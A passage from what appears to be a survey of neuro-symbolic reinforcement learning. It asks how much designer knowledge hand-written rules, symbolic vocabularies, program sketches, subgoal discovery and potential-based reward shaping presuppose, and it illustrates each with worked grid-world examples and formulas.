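A decision tree can test a lander's vertical speed only if someone has supplied it as an input. The second objection is that whoever supplies the knowledge must already know the solution, not only which inputs to provide, so training adds little that people did not know.

### What the designer has to know

To write a rule that recommends an action, such as "if the bird is too low, flap", a designer has to know that the action is good in that situation. A rule that forbids an action doesn't require this knowledge, since a person can know that driving into a wall is bad without knowing where the car should go instead. Even a rule that recommends an action covers only some situations, while a policy needs an action for every state the agent reaches.

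A planner can reason about keys and ladders only if someone has decided that they matter and given it symbols for them. However, the designer can include symbols that may turn out to be irrelevant and let the agent work out which ones matter. For example, the Pong agent's symbols included the opponent's position, which a good player does not need.

A person can know what an agent should do without being able to program each step. Anyone who has seen the first room of Montezuma's Revenge can say "fetch the key, then open the door", but few people could write down the more than 200 actions this takes. The objection that explicit knowledge helps most where the agent has least to learn is therefore weakest in its assumption that a person who can write good rules could have programmed the agent directly.

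The results for SR-DQN also contradict the conclusion. In the small DoorKey grid, the same rules made little difference with one key but helped a great deal with four, where the task was much harder to learn by trial and error.

### A rule that is slightly too strict

How much a designer has to know depends on the exact wording of a rule. Suppose an agent on a grid earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest route takes 6 moves and passes beside a trap, so it returns 94. A detour that stays away from the trap takes 10 moves and returns 90.

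| Rule | What the designer has to know | Best return | Best return if there is no detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a trap | Traps are bad | 94 | 94 |
| Never go near a trap | Another route exists and is worth the extra moves | 90 | The agent cannot reach the goal |
| Take these six moves | The solution | 94 | 94 |

A designer can write the rule "Never enter a trap" without knowing where the goal is, and the agent loses no points by following it. The stricter rule "Never go near a trap" loses the agent 4 points, and it makes the task impossible if there is no detour.

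The stricter rule could still be right if the agent's moves sometimes go wrong. Suppose that on its third move along the short route, the agent slips into the trap with probability p, which costs 100 points and ends the game. The return is then −103. The expected return of the short route is

94(1 − p) − 103p = 94 − 197p

which is below 90 if p is more than about 2%. A designer who forbids the squares next to the trap is therefore guessing the value of p. An agent without this rule can estimate p from experience, but it has to fall into the trap a few times to do so.

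### A scale of presupposed knowledge

The systems in this field differ widely in how much they presuppose. The table starts with the knowledge that comes closest to a solution.

| What people supply | Examples | What the agent still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly a full strategy | The rule for moving the paddle in Breakout, the reward for following the route to the joey in Kangaroo | Timing and execution |
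| A partial or poor strategy | The Flappy Bird rules, KoGuN, ProLoNets, SR-DQN (whose rules came from earlier learning systems) | Corrections, and what to do where no rule applies |
| Subtasks | SDRL, the skills in NEXUS | How to carry out each subtask and, in SDRL, which ones to use |
| A vocabulary | SCoBots, DERRL, SORL | The policy, or the rules that make it up |
| A constraint | The trap rule in Grid World, shields, the specification in deliberative alignment | How to do well within the limits |
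| A manual | SCALAR, the first drafts of the NEXUS rules | How to carry out the skills that a language model derives from the manual |

Some systems belong in more than one row, such as the symbolic version of NEXUS, whose rules are a full strategy for choosing skills.

A method's position in the table does not always match the amount of work it requires from the designer. A constraint can be one sentence long, but a shield that looks ahead also needs a model of the environment, which can be harder to write than a rough strategy. A manual saves the designer work only because somebody else already understood the game and wrote down how to play it.

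A vocabulary can also contain part of the strategy, as the route-to-food feature in Pac-Man does. Xu and Fekri say that their method needs no prior knowledge of how symbolic states change, but a human expert supplies the predicates, some of which are subgoals such as reaching a particular object. The agent learns what each subgoal requires and leads to, but not which subgoals are worth considering.

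### Handwritten action descriptions

Some criticism of handwritten knowledge comes from researchers who want agents to learn it instead. Zhuo and colleagues note that earlier combinations of planning and deep reinforcement learning needed experts to provide the action models, which are often difficult to write for a complicated environment. They also criticise an earlier system that learned action models for still requiring people to define a major part of them in advance. Their own system, SORL, does not need to be given even the number of action models.

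The SORL paper describes the method as learning these models "without being told any knowledge of these models". This is true of the models, but people still choose the propositions from which SORL builds them. SORL therefore answers the criticism only in part, since the designer no longer has to supply the subtasks but must still supply the vocabulary.

Hazra and De Raedt make a similar criticism of SDRL and PEORL, which rely on predefined preconditions and effects. Their own system, DERRL, learns by trial and error. One of its tasks is Blocks World, where the agent has to place one particular block on another, and either may be buried in a stack. DERRL learned two rules:

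- Move a block to the floor if it is at the top of a stack and rests on another block.
- Move a block onto another if both are at the top of their stacks and the goal is to have the first on the second.

The agent learned to clear the stacks first without being told to, and the same rules work for a different pair of blocks or with ten blocks. But the designers had supplied the predicates "top", "on", "is floor" and "goal on". "Top" identifies exactly the blocks the agent can move, and a designer who understood the game less well might have left it out.

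### Program templates

A template specifies the form of a solution without its details. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) represents a policy as a short program that people can read. Searching all possible programs is usually impractical, so the designer supplies a template, called a "sketch", that restricts the search to programs of a certain form.

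The main test was a car-racing simulator. The designers knew that a car can drive well by switching between PID controllers, a standard engineering tool for keeping a quantity near a target. A PID controller combines the current error, the sum of recent errors and the rate of change. The designers did not know the right numbers for the controllers or when to switch between them. To find these, the method first trains a neural network to drive, then searches for a program that imitates it. Like DAgger, the method also uses situations that the program itself gets into, such as heading for a wall.

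One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 (on the simulator's scale) if the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. The acceleration is

3.97e + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of e) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed)

where e is the target engine speed minus the current one. If the engine speed has been 0.40 for the last five readings and the car is in the middle, e is 0.04 and the acceleration is about 0.16. Away from the middle, e is 0 and so is the acceleration.

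The programs could complete a lap but did not perform as well as the neural networks. However, they drove more smoothly and transferred more easily to new tracks, which Verma and colleagues attribute partly to the restrictions in the sketch.

Demin and Ponomaryov (2022) object in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* that the form of such a template is "essentially a hyperparameter dependent on the environment", meaning that someone has to choose it for each task. The criticism is fair, since a sketch made of PID controllers would be of little use in Montezuma's Revenge. But the racing sketch was far from a solution. The search still had to find the numbers and the switching condition, and the acceleration program uses only two of the 29 available sensors.

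Demin and Ponomaryov's own agent has no such template and no reward function. It moves around a 25-by-25 grid and must pick up items of different types in a fixed order. Its sensors detect what is in the nine cells around it and whether it has just picked something up. If its goal is an item of type 3, it may learn to turn towards one and step onto it. This often fails because the agent must already have picked up an item of type 2.

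The program therefore checks whether its plans succeed more often after some earlier event. If the success rate rises by at least 0.2, the event becomes a new symbol, such as "HasType2", which the agent can use in its rules even though nobody supplied it. With three types of item, an agent that could invent any number of subgoals did better than one that could invent only one.

Even this agent depends on settings that suit its environment. In the experiments, a rule's condition could contain only one sensor reading, and a plan could have at most four steps. The method also assumes that an agent never loses a subgoal it has achieved, so it would not suit a game where the agent can drop a key.

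### Agents that go beyond their rules

Agents often end up much better than the rules they started with, and in those cases the designer cannot have supplied the whole solution. For example, KoGuN's rules performed poorly on their own, and training greatly improved the trees that participants built in the wildfire study.

The reply still depends on the reward being right and on the initial rules bringing the agent close enough to it. In the smaller StarCraft task, even a few errors in the expert's tree greatly reduced the final reward. A designer may not need a good strategy, but in a hard task its flaws must not keep the agent from getting near the reward.

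This reply also strengthens the first objection. In KoGuN and ProLoNets, the improvement comes from weights that people cannot easily read. The further such an agent goes beyond its designer's rules, the less those rules explain its behaviour. DERRL avoids this conflict because it learns a set of rules.

In the Taxi experiment, SDRL stopped delivering the passenger when deliveries lost most of their value, although no law required it to. But the expert's laws had to describe the coupon before SDRL could plan to collect it alone. An agent of this kind can recombine its subtasks in ways its designer did not expect, but it cannot plan with a subtask that the laws leave out.

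Learning rules on easy tasks seems to be the best answer, because nobody has to write a strategy. Veronese and colleagues do not require a complete vocabulary either, and they suggest that automated methods could connect the symbols to the environment. Their approach still needs an easy version of the task that an agent can solve without help. Someone also has to judge whether the easy version is similar enough to the hard one for its rules to be useful there.

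The designer must then decide how far to trust the rules. Veronese and colleagues varied the confidence ρ in the DoorKey grid with four keys and found that performance suffered when ρ was 0.5 or lower. It also suffered when ρ was close to 1, because the agent relied too heavily on rules that came from a simpler task. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* explains that setting its own confidence value to exactly 1 would make the rules act as a shield, and the agent could no longer search all the available actions.

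### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can also express knowledge as extra rewards, a technique called reward shaping. Careless shaping changes which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 bicycle-riding experiment that rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of radius 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

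Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the additional reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state, and pays the gain back if it returns.

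In the trap grid, the potential could be the negative of the distance to the goal, counted in squares and ignoring traps. The start is 6 squares away, so its potential is −6, and the goal's potential is 0. Without discounting, a move towards the goal earns 1 extra point and a move away loses 1. The table compares this with a careless bonus of 3 points for every move towards the goal.

| Behaviour | Original return | With the careless bonus | With the potential |
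|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, 6 moves | 94 | 112 | 100 |
| Detour, 10 moves | 90 | 114 | 96 |
| 100 moves back and forth, then the short route | −6 | 162 | 0 |

With the careless bonus, the detour scores higher than the short route because 8 of the detour's 10 moves lead towards the goal. Going back and forth scores higher still, and an agent could do it forever. The potential adds 6 points to every row, so it doesn't change their order.

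This works for any potential because the terms cancel. If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The last does not cancel, so the designer should give every state that ends the game, including the trap, a potential of 0. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started. The Q-values of the best policy therefore change from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same number for every action in a state, so the best action does not change.

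Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. A bonus for obeying a rule depends on the action and generally does not have the required form. The reward-machine agent in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* received small bonuses and penalties of this kind, along with rewards for progress. In DoorKey with four keys, its return stayed at zero throughout training. The bonuses may have misled it, but an agent can also fail because it never finds the goal.

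Potential-based shaping is a good answer to the objection that the designer must know the solution, because a wrong potential does not change the best policy, though it can affect how long the agent takes to find it. As Klassen explains, the ideal potential of a state is the highest return the agent can get from there. In the trap grid, that is 100 minus the number of moves still needed. With this potential, every move along the best route would earn exactly 0 in total and every other move would earn less. The agent would then not need to look ahead, but a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task.

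In practice, designers use rough estimates. One of the test tasks of Ng and colleagues was a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order and then go to the goal. Their simpler potential was

Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is a rough estimate of the number of steps the task takes. After two flags, the potential is −t/2, meaning that about half the work remains. This presupposes the list of subtasks and a way to track progress, but not a route between the flags.

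A poor estimate can make learning much slower. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for Q-learning with a table, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values. Given the same experiences, an agent with shaping and an agent with these initial values make the same updates, and they choose actions with the same probabilities as long as those depend only on the differences between Q-values. Earlier research had shown that initial values below the true ones can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task, so Wiewiora advises choosing the potential carefully.

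The equivalence also shows why this kind of knowledge does not make an agent interpretable. The potential is part of the starting estimates, which learning then corrects, so nothing readable remains of it in the finished policy. The same is true of an acceleration rule once its influence has faded.
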